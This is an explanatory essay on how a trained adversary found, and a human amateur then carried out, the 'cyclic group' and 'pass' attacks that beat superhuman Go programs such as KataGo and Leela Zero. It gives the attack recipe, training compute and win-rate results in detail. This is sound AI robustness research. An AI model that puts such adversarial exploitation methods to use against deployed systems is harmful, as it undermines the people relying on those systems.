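# Can humans beat superhuman game AIs with simple strategies and no algorithmic help?

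## Go, KataGo and the three kinds of algorithmic help

Programs for the two-player board game Go have been superhuman since the late 2010s, meaning that they beat the best human players in ordinary play. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, still won repeatedly against several of them, including KataGo, which no professional can beat on even terms. No program advised him during the games, and his method was simple. He lured the program into building a closed loop of stones, surrounded the loop, and captured it before the program defended it. But he learned this method from the games of another program, which a team he belonged to had trained solely to beat KataGo (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

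Whether a human beat a superhuman program without algorithmic help depends on which kind of help is meant, and on whether he outplayed the program or used a flaw in it. Understanding both distinctions takes a little knowledge of Go and of how KataGo picks its moves.

### The Go that the attack requires

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes its stones off the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

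An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of them, that a group encloses. Once the opponent has filled every outside liberty, a single eye does not save the group, because a stone played into it takes the last liberty. Two separate eyes save it because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or enough room to make them. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is dead, although its stones usually stay on the board until the end because nobody needs to capture them. Calling a group dead is therefore a prediction that assumes good play, and it can be wrong. If the stones around the group run out of liberties, the group comes back to life. The same rules apply to a cyclic group, whose stones form a closed loop, usually around enemy stones.

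Sometimes the players could go on capturing and recapturing a single stone forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so a player must first move elsewhere, preferably with a threat that the opponent has to answer. Most rule sets extend this to a superko rule, which bars any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, distinguish positional superko, which compares only the stones on the board, from situational superko, which also includes whose turn it is.

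The game ends when both players pass one after the other. Under the scoring that KataGo mostly trained on, a player gets one point for each intersection they occupy or surround. White moves second and receives extra points, called komi, to compensate. Komi is typically 7.5 points (6.5 in the matches of Wang and colleagues), and the half point rules out a draw. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules in Wang and colleagues' matches have no such step. Except for stones inside provably safe territory, the board is scored as it stands, so a hopeless stone left in the opponent's area can make the opponent lose the points for that area.

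Players of unequal strength even out the game with handicap stones, which the weaker player has on the board before the first move. Nine is the usual maximum, and Wang and colleagues judge that a professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, with each step worth roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have separate dan ranks, from 1 to 9, which are much closer together in strength.

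### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network takes a board position as input. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being good, and the value output estimates who will win. KataGo can play from the policy output alone, but it normally uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations.

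The search, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes in detail, grows a tree one position at a time. Each step, a playout, starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position along the way it follows the move $c$ with the highest score

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of all positions examined so far that follow the move, $P(c)$ is the move's probability from the policy output, $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total across all the alternatives. The walk ends when it reaches a position outside the tree. The program then adds that position, has the network evaluate it, and updates the averages for the moves leading to it. After the last playout, KataGo nearly always plays the move with the most playouts.

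The score's second term is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as a move is searched more, so the search eventually tries other moves. The search can therefore correct the network, but slowly, because it tries the network's preferred moves first. In Wu's version, an untried move starts with the value of the position before it, minus a penalty of up to 0.2. If the policy gives the move a probability of one in a thousand, its bonus after N playouts is 1.1 × 0.001 × √N, which offsets the full penalty only after about 33,000 playouts. The search would try the move sooner if the preferred moves turned out badly.

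Search is usually measured in visits, the number of positions examined before each move. One visit means the network plays without search. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Search helps against a trap if the tree reaches far enough to include the capture, because the evaluation reflects the loss once the stones are off the board. Wang and colleagues therefore use moves-to-capture to measure how hard an attack is to detect. They count the moves from the last point at which the victim (the program under attack) could still have saved the game until its group is captured. The count assumes the fastest possible capture but includes any delaying moves that the victim actually made. A modest search finds a trap with a low count in time, but as the count rises, the victim must search further ahead, through many more possible sequences.

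KataGo learned to produce both outputs through self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. In each training game, two copies of the current network play each other with search. Training then pushes the policy output towards the moves the search rated best and the value output towards the actual result. The improved network plays the next games. Wu's first main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced about 4.2 million games. The network Wang and colleagues mainly attacked, which they call Latest, was trained on over 56 million games.

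### How strong it is

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of Latest on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins in eleven games. They tied the scale to goratings.org, a ranking of professionals whose top player was then rated 3,845.

Wang and colleagues estimate the strength of Latest without search by comparing it with other programs. ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 while searching 80,000 visits per move. They assume it would beat the best living player at least nine times in ten, which gives it a rating of 4,245 or higher. Its final version was about 150 points stronger, which raises the estimate to 4,395. The best network in Wu's original paper was slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits, and Wang and colleagues suppose that it would match it at 80,000.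 Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against a comparable network using 1,600 visits, a deficit of about 823 points. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 more. Subtracting both from 4,395 leaves about 2,738, the level of a weak professional.

Rankings on KGS, an online Go server, point to a similar level. Bots that ran a slightly older network without search stood among the top 100 European players there, and the team's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, uses that label. (The main text of the paper also calls the searchless network competitive with top professionals, which its own calculation does not support.)

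Search makes Latest much stronger. With 8 visits it gains 325 Elo points and would rank within the world's top 500. Beyond 128 visits it is superhuman by this measure, and at 512 it reaches about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. Wang and colleagues give no Elo figure for 4,096 visits, the setting of the best-known results against Latest, and say only that it is much stronger than the best human players. Their measured ratings rise nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of visits, so its rating at that setting should be well above 4,500. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold at 64 visits for a later KataGo network, from December 2023.

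This calculation does not use any games between Latest and a professional. Its assumption about ELF OpenGo is generous, because twenty wins out of twenty are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true win rate as low as 83 per cent, and only two of the four opponents ranked in the top five. Still, an error of two or three hundred points would not bring 4,096 visits within human reach. The calculation also assumes that leads add up, so that a player far ahead of B must be even further ahead of everyone B beats. That assumption matters more here, though it is a fair approximation among players of ordinary Go.

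### Playing better and exploiting a flaw

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to attack KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the KataGo network Latest at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Latest is far stronger than any professional. Yet a team member who was a novice at Go beat the adversary, and when the public could play it on the Go server KGS for a month, its rating settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games. The adversary chose its moves as if each human opponent were KataGo, which may have weakened its play, though the team doubts that a better model of human players would have changed much.

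The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. Game theorists call this kind of cycle, also found in rock-paper-scissors, non-transitivity. It is good evidence that the adversary exploits a weakness specific to KataGo, because a program that was simply better at Go than KataGo would also crush novices. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this cycle, and they say they would hesitate to call a new program an attack if it beat KataGo by being stronger overall, even if it took little compute to train.

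The same test works for Pelrine, who is good at Go, unlike the adversary. His results form the same kind of cycle, because he beats KataGo, which beats professionals who are stronger than he is.

There was some theoretical reason to expect few such circles among the strongest players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) represents games such as Go as a spinning top, where height is strength in the ordinary, transitive sense and the width at each height is the number of circles among strategies of that strength. Wang and colleagues read this as a prediction that play becomes more transitive as skill grows, so comparisons among programs like KataGo should produce few surprises. Records of human play in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, are consistent with this. *JiangJun* (2023), using more than 10,000 online games, finds that non-transitivity is strongest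 in the middle of the strength range. It also reports a circle among successive versions of a self-trained xiangqi program. The Go adversary is harder to reconcile with the theory, because its circle includes both a player of beginner's strength and a superhuman one.

### Exploitability, and what self-play leaves in place

An Elo rating averages over the opponents a player has met. Exploitability looks at the worst opponent instead. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a value $v$, the payoff that a player can secure when both sides play perfectly. Now fix the victim's way of playing, $\pi$. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against $\pi$ in particular, whatever it would earn against others. Exploitability is the gap between the two:

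$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma,\pi) - v$$

where $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average payoff of an opponent who plays $\sigma$. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and let the players draw lots for colours. By symmetry $v$ is then 0, and exploitability lies between 0 and 1. An adversary that wins 97.3 per cent of such games earns 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. That is a lower bound, because some other strategy might do better still.

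Nobody can compute exactly how exploitable a Go program is. Finding a best response requires a pass through the entire game tree, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, and Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. They instead used search and reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response, which learned to exploit a copy of AlphaZero, the self-trained DeepMind program whose design KataGo builds on.

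High exploitability alone is weak evidence of a serious flaw in KataGo. Both players in Go can see the whole game state, so a perfect player would presumably beat KataGo in almost every game, which would also push exploitability close to 1. The important questions are how much computation it takes to find the best response and how well its user has to play. Wang and colleagues therefore report the computation behind their adversary along with its win rate. Tseng and colleagues add a standard that requires no computation, under which a program is "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. A win over KataGo by a beginner-level adversary, or by an amateur playing from memory, is far more informative than the exploitability figure alone.

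Self-play did not train this easily exploited weakness out of KataGo. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone, and in a game of this kind an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. In the classic version, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. KataGo instead trains against a copy of its current self, and in a non-transitive game a learner that responds only to the latest opponent can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

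Results also correct the value output only in positions that arise in training, and only if the result contradicts the forecast. Suppose that both copies rate some kind of group as safe when it is not. The copy that owns the group doesn't defend it, and the other copy doesn't attack it, so the group survives and the result seems to confirm the wrong rating. KataGo's training adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search so that unexpected moves get tried. But this noise brings up single odd moves, whereas an encirclement can take a hundred moves, many of which look poor until the last few. Wang and colleagues remark that self-play will already have turned up most easy exploits. The remaining exploits are those that two identical players don't reveal to each other. Tseng and colleagues similarly conjecture that an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.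 Czarnecki and colleagues' remedy is to train against a whole population of strategies.

### Discovery, learning, execution

A program can help an attacker at three stages: discovery (finding the weakness), learning (studying how to use it) and execution (choosing moves during the game). An attacker can have help at one stage and not another, so the phrase "without algorithmic help" may apply to only some of them.

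| Attacker | Discovery | Learning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained adversary | Program | Program | Program |
| Pelrine in the games of 2023 | Program | Program (the adversary's game records) | No help |
| A player who reads a description of the attack | Program, at one remove | No help | No help |
| A player who finds a weakness over the board | No help | No help | No help |

Pelrine's famous games belong in the second row because he had algorithmic help in discovering and learning the attack, but not in executing it. Wang and colleagues' claim that human experts can carry out the attack "without algorithmic assistance" is about execution, and it is correct. They also report that the team did not know of the weakness until the training run had produced an adversary that used it, and that Pelrine studied that adversary's games before he played his own.

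The stages also provide evidence on different questions. A person who executes the attack unaided has to remember it, so it must be a pattern that works against varied replies, not a long list of exact moves that happens to beat one network. But unaided execution provides very little evidence about whether people would have found the pattern by themselves. Answering that requires cases from the last row.

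Practice against the victim is a borderline case, because the victim is itself a program and a person who plays it fifty times learns from it. Wang and colleagues note that humans can play the same bot repeatedly and adjust while the bot stays the same, so in a sense they are already running adversarial attacks on it. It seems reasonable to count such games as unaided, since a player can learn this much from any opponent. But a player who opens KataGo's own evaluation of a position to see where it goes wrong has had help in discovery, even if no second program was involved, because KataGo does part of the finding.

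## How a trained program discovered the attack

The project that produced the cyclic attack began with a position that Michael Dennis, a member of the team, built by hand. Black's stones stand in several unconnected groups beside a large white group. Black can win by following a rule simple enough for a beginner. If White plays between two black groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two. The black stones eventually form a single wall around the white group and capture it. Yet when KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40 per cent of the games. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the plan is hard for the program because one mistake in a long sequence ruins it.

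The position looks nothing like a real game, and a victim can prevent its opponent from reaching it. To beat KataGo from an empty board, an opponent must steer an ordinary game towards a position that KataGo misjudges. The team trained a program to find a way to do this.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with a method they call victim-play instead of self-play. The adversary played every training game against a victim whose network never changed. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat the victim, not to imitate it.

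During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The only extra thing it could do was run the victim's network on any position and read the output, which anyone who can run a copy of the victim can also do. It could not see the weights, the numbers inside the network.

The adversary used the victim's network to predict replies. A normal search models the opponent as choosing moves the same way the searching program does, which is inaccurate when the two play very differently. On its own turns in the search tree, the adversary selects moves with essentially the same formula as KataGo. On the victim's turns, it samples a reply from the policy output of the victim's network. A move that would be terrible against a good player can therefore score well if the victim's network tends to answer it badly.

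This prediction is essentially exact for a victim that plays without search. A victim that searches will sometimes find a better reply than its policy output suggests, so the prediction understates the victim's strength. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but the computation required grows with the number of visits the victim uses. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need up to about 2.5 million network evaluations to choose one move. They therefore used the policy-based prediction for training and most of their tests.

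The adversary's network started from random values because starting from KataGo's weights would have broken the limit on access. The team also expected a random start to encourage the discovery of weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might have become a stronger version of KataGo. The network was small, and needs roughly a fiftieth of the computation that Latest needs to evaluate a position.

Because the adversary started out random, it lost almost every game at first and had little to learn from. The team built on KataGo's training code, which helped because it also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point, and the network can learn these even from lost games. The team also trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved throughout its training, so the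 adversary could start against a weak one and move to the next once it won more than half its games.

### The pass attack

In the first run, the adversary trained against versions of KataGo playing without search, starting with a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and ending with Latest. It then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. Training took 20.4 GPU-days on Nvidia V100 processors, about 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train Latest.

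The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secures one corner and leaves stray stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo has a far larger area. KataGo then passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Because the stray stones are still on the board, KataGo gets no points for the territory around them, and the adversary's corner is enough to win. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. On average, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before it lost by about 86 points.

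Some observers suspected that KataGo was simply passing, as a person would, in a game that any human opponent would concede. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play, and that it lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The wins were therefore legitimate, but a little search was enough to stop the attack when the adversary predicted KataGo's replies with the method that takes less compute. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent once KataGo used 8 visits, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

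The team then blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule. The patched KataGo may pass only when every legal move it has left lies inside territory that is provably its own. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The patched version otherwise plays about as well as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the patch was meant to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack". The team had to make that choice because nothing in the training process discouraged a trick that won nearly every game.

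### The cyclic attack

The team repeated the method against patched victims but started from a much earlier checkpoint. Once the adversary could beat the patched Latest playing without search, the curriculum raised the victim's search in stages from 2 visits to 131,072. The final adversary trained for 545 million steps and won by capturing cyclic groups.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
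|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Latest, patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Latest, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Latest | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results against the unpatched network are important because the patch itself has a flaw. In a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones, the right move can be to pass, but the patch usually forbids passing. The team trained another adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random values, and this adversary learned to set up such standoffs. It consistently beat the patched Latest but lost to the unpatched version. The cyclic adversary beats both, so its success does not depend on the patch. The difference between the two adversaries also suggests that the weakness an adversary finds depends partly on its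 initial values.

More search helps the victim, but slowly. Raising the search from 4,096 visits to ten million, a factor of about 2,400, lowers the adversary's win rate by about 25 percentage points, give or take about 12, because the win rate at ten million visits comes from 50 games. The team also took five positions in which KataGo, at a million visits, had missed its last chance to save the game. Given a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

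In a typical win, against the patched Latest at 1,600 visits, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chances at above 90 per cent before move 10. On move 20 the adversary began a small square group that any player would call dead. From move 74, over more than a hundred moves, it used those stones to help encircle the black stones around them, which gradually closed into a loop. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple defensive move that even a person with a few months' experience might have found. After that the loop was lost, although play went on for another 109 moves.

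Training this adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, equal to one GPU running for about six years. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14.0 per cent of the computation used to train Latest. Their figure for Latest is a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller. The adversary played only about a million training games, under 2 per cent of KataGo's total. Its share of the computation was much higher because the victim searched heavily in every late training game.

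Most of the compute therefore went into making the attack reliable against search. After 750 GPU-days of training, an earlier version of the adversary won 64.6 per cent of its games against the patched Latest at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 GPU-days it won 94 per cent. The last thousand GPU-days raised that win rate by less than two percentage points, but they also prepared the adversary for victims that search much more.

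### From tactical tricks to a readable plan

The team sampled games about every tenth of the training run to see how the strategy developed. At each point, an expert player reviewed five of the attacking program's games against each of four patched victims: two early checkpoints without search, Latest without search, and Latest with 4,096 visits.

Early in training, the adversary regularly beat only the weakest checkpoint. It won by capturing stones that the victim could have saved until shortly before the capture, and the reviewer found no consistent strategy that a person could understand. The games did suggest that KataGo's early networks, without search, misjudge liberties in many kinds of positions.

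By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating Latest when Latest played without search, and its games followed a pattern. It lured the victim into building one large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with ko fights and single stones in atari. The game often ended when the victim filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, and the adversary then captured the whole group. The group sometimes formed a loop but more often did not. The victim could usually save itself right up to the capture, so a search could easily detect the trap, and the adversary won almost no games when the victim searched with 4,096 visits.

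The weakest checkpoint, previously the easiest to beat, became harder to beat. The reviewer attributes this to its playing many defensive moves whether or not it needed them, much as human beginners do. Because the trap left so many adversary stones open to capture, some of those moves happened to save the large group. The Latest checkpoint played more efficiently and lost more often.

From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly used the cyclic attack. It did very well against Latest without search but continued to struggle against search until nearly 500 million steps. The reviewer hypothesized that its traps were still too short. Wins against 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves-to-capture, and many of the adversary's traps had fewer. Its traps became longer towards the end of training. The team compared 25 wins by a version from 498 million steps, against a victim with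 1,600 visits, with 25 wins by the finished adversary against ten million visits. The average moves-to-capture was 6.4 in the first set and 8.4 in the second, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014).

A person could not have learned much from the adversary's early games, because the weaknesses it found first were scattered tactical oversights. The one it settled on can be described in a sentence and leaves a human plenty of time to exploit it. The loops became the main method well before the adversary could beat a searching victim, so the need to defeat deep search can at most explain why the traps grew longer. It doesn't explain why people can read the attack, even though a trap that must stay hidden for many moves tends to be a large structure. This record also comes from a single training run.

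The cyclic pattern was dominant by about 270 million training steps, long before the adversary won often against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Finding the pattern must therefore have taken less than the 750 GPU-days used to train the version that won 64.6 per cent of its games at that setting, or under 5 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

### A weak player with one strong idea

This computation did not produce a good Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, was the novice who beat the adversary. He won by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White, and beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points with either colour, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary's beginner's rating on KGS also suggests that it plays poorly.

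The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and searching beyond that brought no gain. In all ten of the losses to KataGo that the team reviewed, the adversary had set up a cyclic group or was one stone short of it. In four of them, it could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn but let it escape, sometimes because its search had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. The adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it set up a cyclic group.

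Wang and colleagues then ran the adversary, without further training, against two other programs at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against the open-source program Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. Its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its opponents' moves kept departing from its plan. The rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The results suggest that both programs share KataGo's weakness, but that much of the adversary's timing is specific to KataGo. An attacker who understands the idea and can adjust to unexpected replies should do better, as Pelrine did against Leela Zero.

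### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues had independently developed a very similar method at DeepMind. Once one player's strategy is fixed, finding a best response to it is a problem with only one decision-maker, which standard reinforcement learning can handle. Their search, like the adversary's, uses the opponent's own policy to model the opponent's moves. They first tested the method on games small enough to compute a best response exactly. Against opponents that moved at random, it usually scored at least 95 per cent of what a perfect exploiter would.

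They trained for 100,000 learning steps, compared with 800,000 in the AlphaZero set-up they copied, but each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips just to generate games. Wang and colleagues quote win rates for the Go attacker of 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

That victim's strength is hard to establish because the program is proprietary and has no record against humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated it by using earlier results to link the program to two older Go programs and to the professional Lee Sedol. Depending on which chain of results they used, their estimates for AlphaZero at 800 visits range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. The experiment is good evidence that the method works on a second self-trained program, but weaker evidence about superhuman play. Outsiders also cannot play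 the victim to test whether a person could use the same exploit.

### Did the discovery need a search like this?

To test whether KataGo would lose to any sufficiently strange play, Wang and colleagues wrote four simple attackers by hand. One plays randomly among the outermost free points, and another fills those points in order so that its stones form a spiral. The third plays random legal moves anywhere. The last plays mirror Go, an old trick among human players, copying each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of a diagonal. All four pass if passing would win the game.

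The edge attacker did best, winning 45 per cent of its games against Latest when Latest played Black without search. Most of the four attackers' wins were due to White's komi. None of them worked well once KataGo used even 4 visits of search. Against the patched Latest, all four failed even when it played without search, except that mirror Go occasionally won. This suggests that most of their earlier wins came from KataGo passing too soon. An older checkpoint without search lost every game to both the edge and random attackers, but once patched it lost only to mirror Go.

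Wang and colleagues take these failures as evidence that the cyclic adversary "has learned a relatively sophisticated exploit". The results show that odd moves alone are not enough. They show much less about what a person could have found, because none of the four attackers tries to surround or capture anything. A Go player looking for weaknesses would set up unusual fights and watch for the program to misjudge one, rather than play along the edge at random.

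Wang and colleagues also note that enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. They conclude that learned attacks may be an important tool for uncovering hard-to-find flaws. This is decent evidence that ordinary use rarely exposes the cyclic weakness, but most of those people wanted a training partner or an analysis of their games, and nobody counted how many were trying to break the program. The experiment had no comparison group of strong players given a few months and the same goal. Dennis's position is slight evidence that people can find such flaws without a learned attack, since he went looking for a blind spot and built one by hand, though it was useless in a real game.

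Other kinds of machine search might also need less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes both the KataGo and the AlphaZero attacks as dependent on compute-intensive tree search, and proposes MADRID, which looks for situations in which a program fails without training an attacker. MADRID still counts as algorithmic help, and finding such a situation doesn't provide a strategy for reaching it. But the 2,223 GPU-days are only what one successful method used, so they don't set a minimum for the compute another method would need or the time a person would need at the board.

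## How a human learned the attack and won with it

The adversary's network outputs moves without explanation, so Kellin Pelrine had to work out the strategy behind them from its game records. The games he then played were in effect an experiment with one subject.

### The player and the conditions

Pelrine is far stronger than an average club player but not a professional. The online explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* cites an American ratings page that seems to list him as a 6 dan amateur when he was active, and compares that level to an international master in chess. The Financial Times, which broke the story in February 2023, described him as "one level below the top amateur ranking", which agrees, since amateur ranks end at about 7 dan. Asia Economy's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* changed this to second place among American amateurs, which is a different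 claim.

Pelrine knew the adversary's games unusually well. He was the team's resident Go expert, and Wang and colleagues credit him with analyzing its strategy. *Human games* states that he had no algorithmic help apart from studying those games. The adversary could consult KataGo's network at every move to predict its reply, whereas Pelrine had to predict the replies himself.

He played his longest series on the Go server KGS, under the same conditions as any human user, against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection with the team. It ranked as a 9 dan and was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. He also played KataGo and Leela Zero with a fixed number of visits per move. The KataGo game used a network that David Wu had trained for a tournament. This network was newer than Latest and, according to *Human games*, should be at least as strong.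 *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) dates his defeat of KataGo to 2022, shortly before the press reported it.

### The recipe

Wang and colleagues reduce the attack to three steps:

1. Set up a small "inside" group, and let or lure the program into surrounding it. The program's surrounding stones link up into a loop, the cyclic group.
2. Surround the loop from outside.
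3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.

All the while, the attacker must secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

A surrounded loop can still live by making two eyes, breaking out, or capturing some of the surrounding stones. The explainer therefore recommends giving the inner group just enough room to live, so that the program cannot capture that group and free the loop. An attacker can also start the encirclement later, from dead stones in the program's territory, much as the adversary does with its small square group.

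According to the explainer, the outer wall does not need two eyes of its own, as long as it keeps the loop from reaching the rest of the board. A wall this weak would be risky against a good human player, who would attack it and start a capturing race, in which each side tries to fill the other's liberties first.

The attacker often seems to be losing this race, but the explainer advises starting it anyway. Suppose the loop has ten liberties, the wall has six, and it is the attacker's turn. With correct play, the program captures the wall first. The attacker needs ten moves to capture the loop, and the program gets nine turns in that time. It needs six of them to capture the wall, so if it spends four elsewhere, the attacker wins. Programs under this attack do spend many turns elsewhere, often on small, slack moves like those they play when comfortably ahead. Some of those moves make a threat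 the attacker must answer, but many do not.

Several newspapers described the method less accurately. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes the attacker building a large loop around an opponent's group and distracting the computer by playing in other areas. This leaves out the victim's own loop, without which the program would probably have defended in time. The method also involves no distraction. The attacker plays elsewhere to gain territory or answer threats, and the program neglects its loop without being distracted.

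Territory matters because even a large capture may not be enough to win. Each captured stone moves the score by about two points, since the victim loses a point and the attacker gains one. Capturing a loop of 40 stones is therefore worth about 80 points, plus any territory that goes with it. An attacker who is further behind than that will still lose after capturing the loop. Pelrine's only loss in 15 even games on KGS happened this way.

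### The win over KataGo at 100,000 visits

Wang and colleagues publish four positions from the KataGo game, in which Pelrine played White. KataGo used 100,000 visits, roughly 780 times as many as Latest needs to be superhuman.

By move 36 Pelrine had set up his inner group towards the top right of the board. By move 95 he had arranged the surrounding stones so that Black's best move was to fill the missing part of the loop, as a strong human player would also have done. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to protect the loop. To get the loop closed, Pelrine only needed KataGo to play well, which helps explain how he could manage without the adversary's predictions of KataGo's replies.

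By move 122 White's stones surrounded the loop, but KataGo could still have defended it. By move 210 none of Black's stones in the top right could avoid capture, and KataGo resigned. Each player had 44 turns between those two positions. The loop must have become impossible to save before the end, so KataGo had fewer than 44 chances to rescue it, though probably still a good many.

Against Leela Zero, also at 100,000 visits, Pelrine took a risk that he could hardly have justified against a careful opponent. At move 95, he tried to surround Leela Zero's loop instead of safely connecting his own stones. He completed the encirclement by move 156, but Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the groups around the loop. It did not, and it resigned at move 199.

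The published even game against JBXKata005 shows how early the fight can be over. Pelrine, playing Black, had the frame of the loop in place by move 41 and a loose encirclement by move 133. By move 189 the loop still had several liberties, but the bot could no longer save it. The bot resigned at move 237, after the capture. A search has to look a long way ahead to see a loss of this kind in time. (The gap of 48 moves is not the same as moves-to-capture, which assumes that the attacker captures as fast as possible.)

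When Pelrine gave the same bot nine stones, the opening was slightly harder for him because the bot's stones surrounded his inner group from the start. His encirclement at move 141 had many defects. Wang and colleagues judge that the bot could easily have made two eyes inside it or captured key stones. The bot did neither and resigned at move 227.

### The results

The intervals in the table are exact 95 per cent confidence intervals. Each gives the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the result.

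| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result | 95% interval for his win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even game | 14 wins in 15 games | 68% to 99.8% |
| JBXKata005 | Opponent receives 3, 5 or 9 stones | Won at every handicap | – |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 games | 30% to 93% |
| KataGo, tournament network | 100,000 visits | 1 published win | – |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | 1 published win | – |

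Luck cannot explain the two series. Even if Pelrine ordinarily beat Leela Zero at 4,096 visits one time in ten, which is generous for an amateur, he would win six or more games out of nine only about once in 16,000 attempts. An Elo rating based only on his 15 even games against JBXKata005 would put him about 460 points above the strongest bot on the server. Nobody believes he is that good at Go, and non-transitive results can produce Elo ratings like this one.

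The win rates are much less certain. He did worse against Leela Zero than against JBXKata005, but a gap at least that large would appear about 13 per cent of the time if the two were equally easy to beat. The intervals also assume that his chance of winning stayed constant throughout each series, but a player who meets the same opponent 15 times will probably improve.

The published record does not include a full count of his attempts or practice games. For the two series, this leaves more doubt about how often the attack works than about whether it works. If he had lost 30 unreported games to JBXKata005 before winning 14 out of 15, he would still have won 31 per cent overall, whereas an ordinary amateur would win almost none. The single wins at 100,000 visits are more sensitive to missing games and are too few to estimate a win rate. They are still informative because both programs lost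 a loop that Pelrine had set out to capture, whereas a program that blunders at random might lose an occasional game in many different ways.

The other main limitation is that the only subject was also an author of the paper. He had a stake in the outcome, and the claim that he played without help comes from his own team. Anyone can check from the published game records that he won by the stated method, but not whether he had help. Results from players outside the team address this concern better than any statement from the team could.

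Engadget, Vice and PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* changed the most quoted number, reporting that Pelrine beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. Early on, RobertJasiek complained in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, on a Go forum, that the Financial Times article left it unclear which program had lost, and asked whether it was KataGo.

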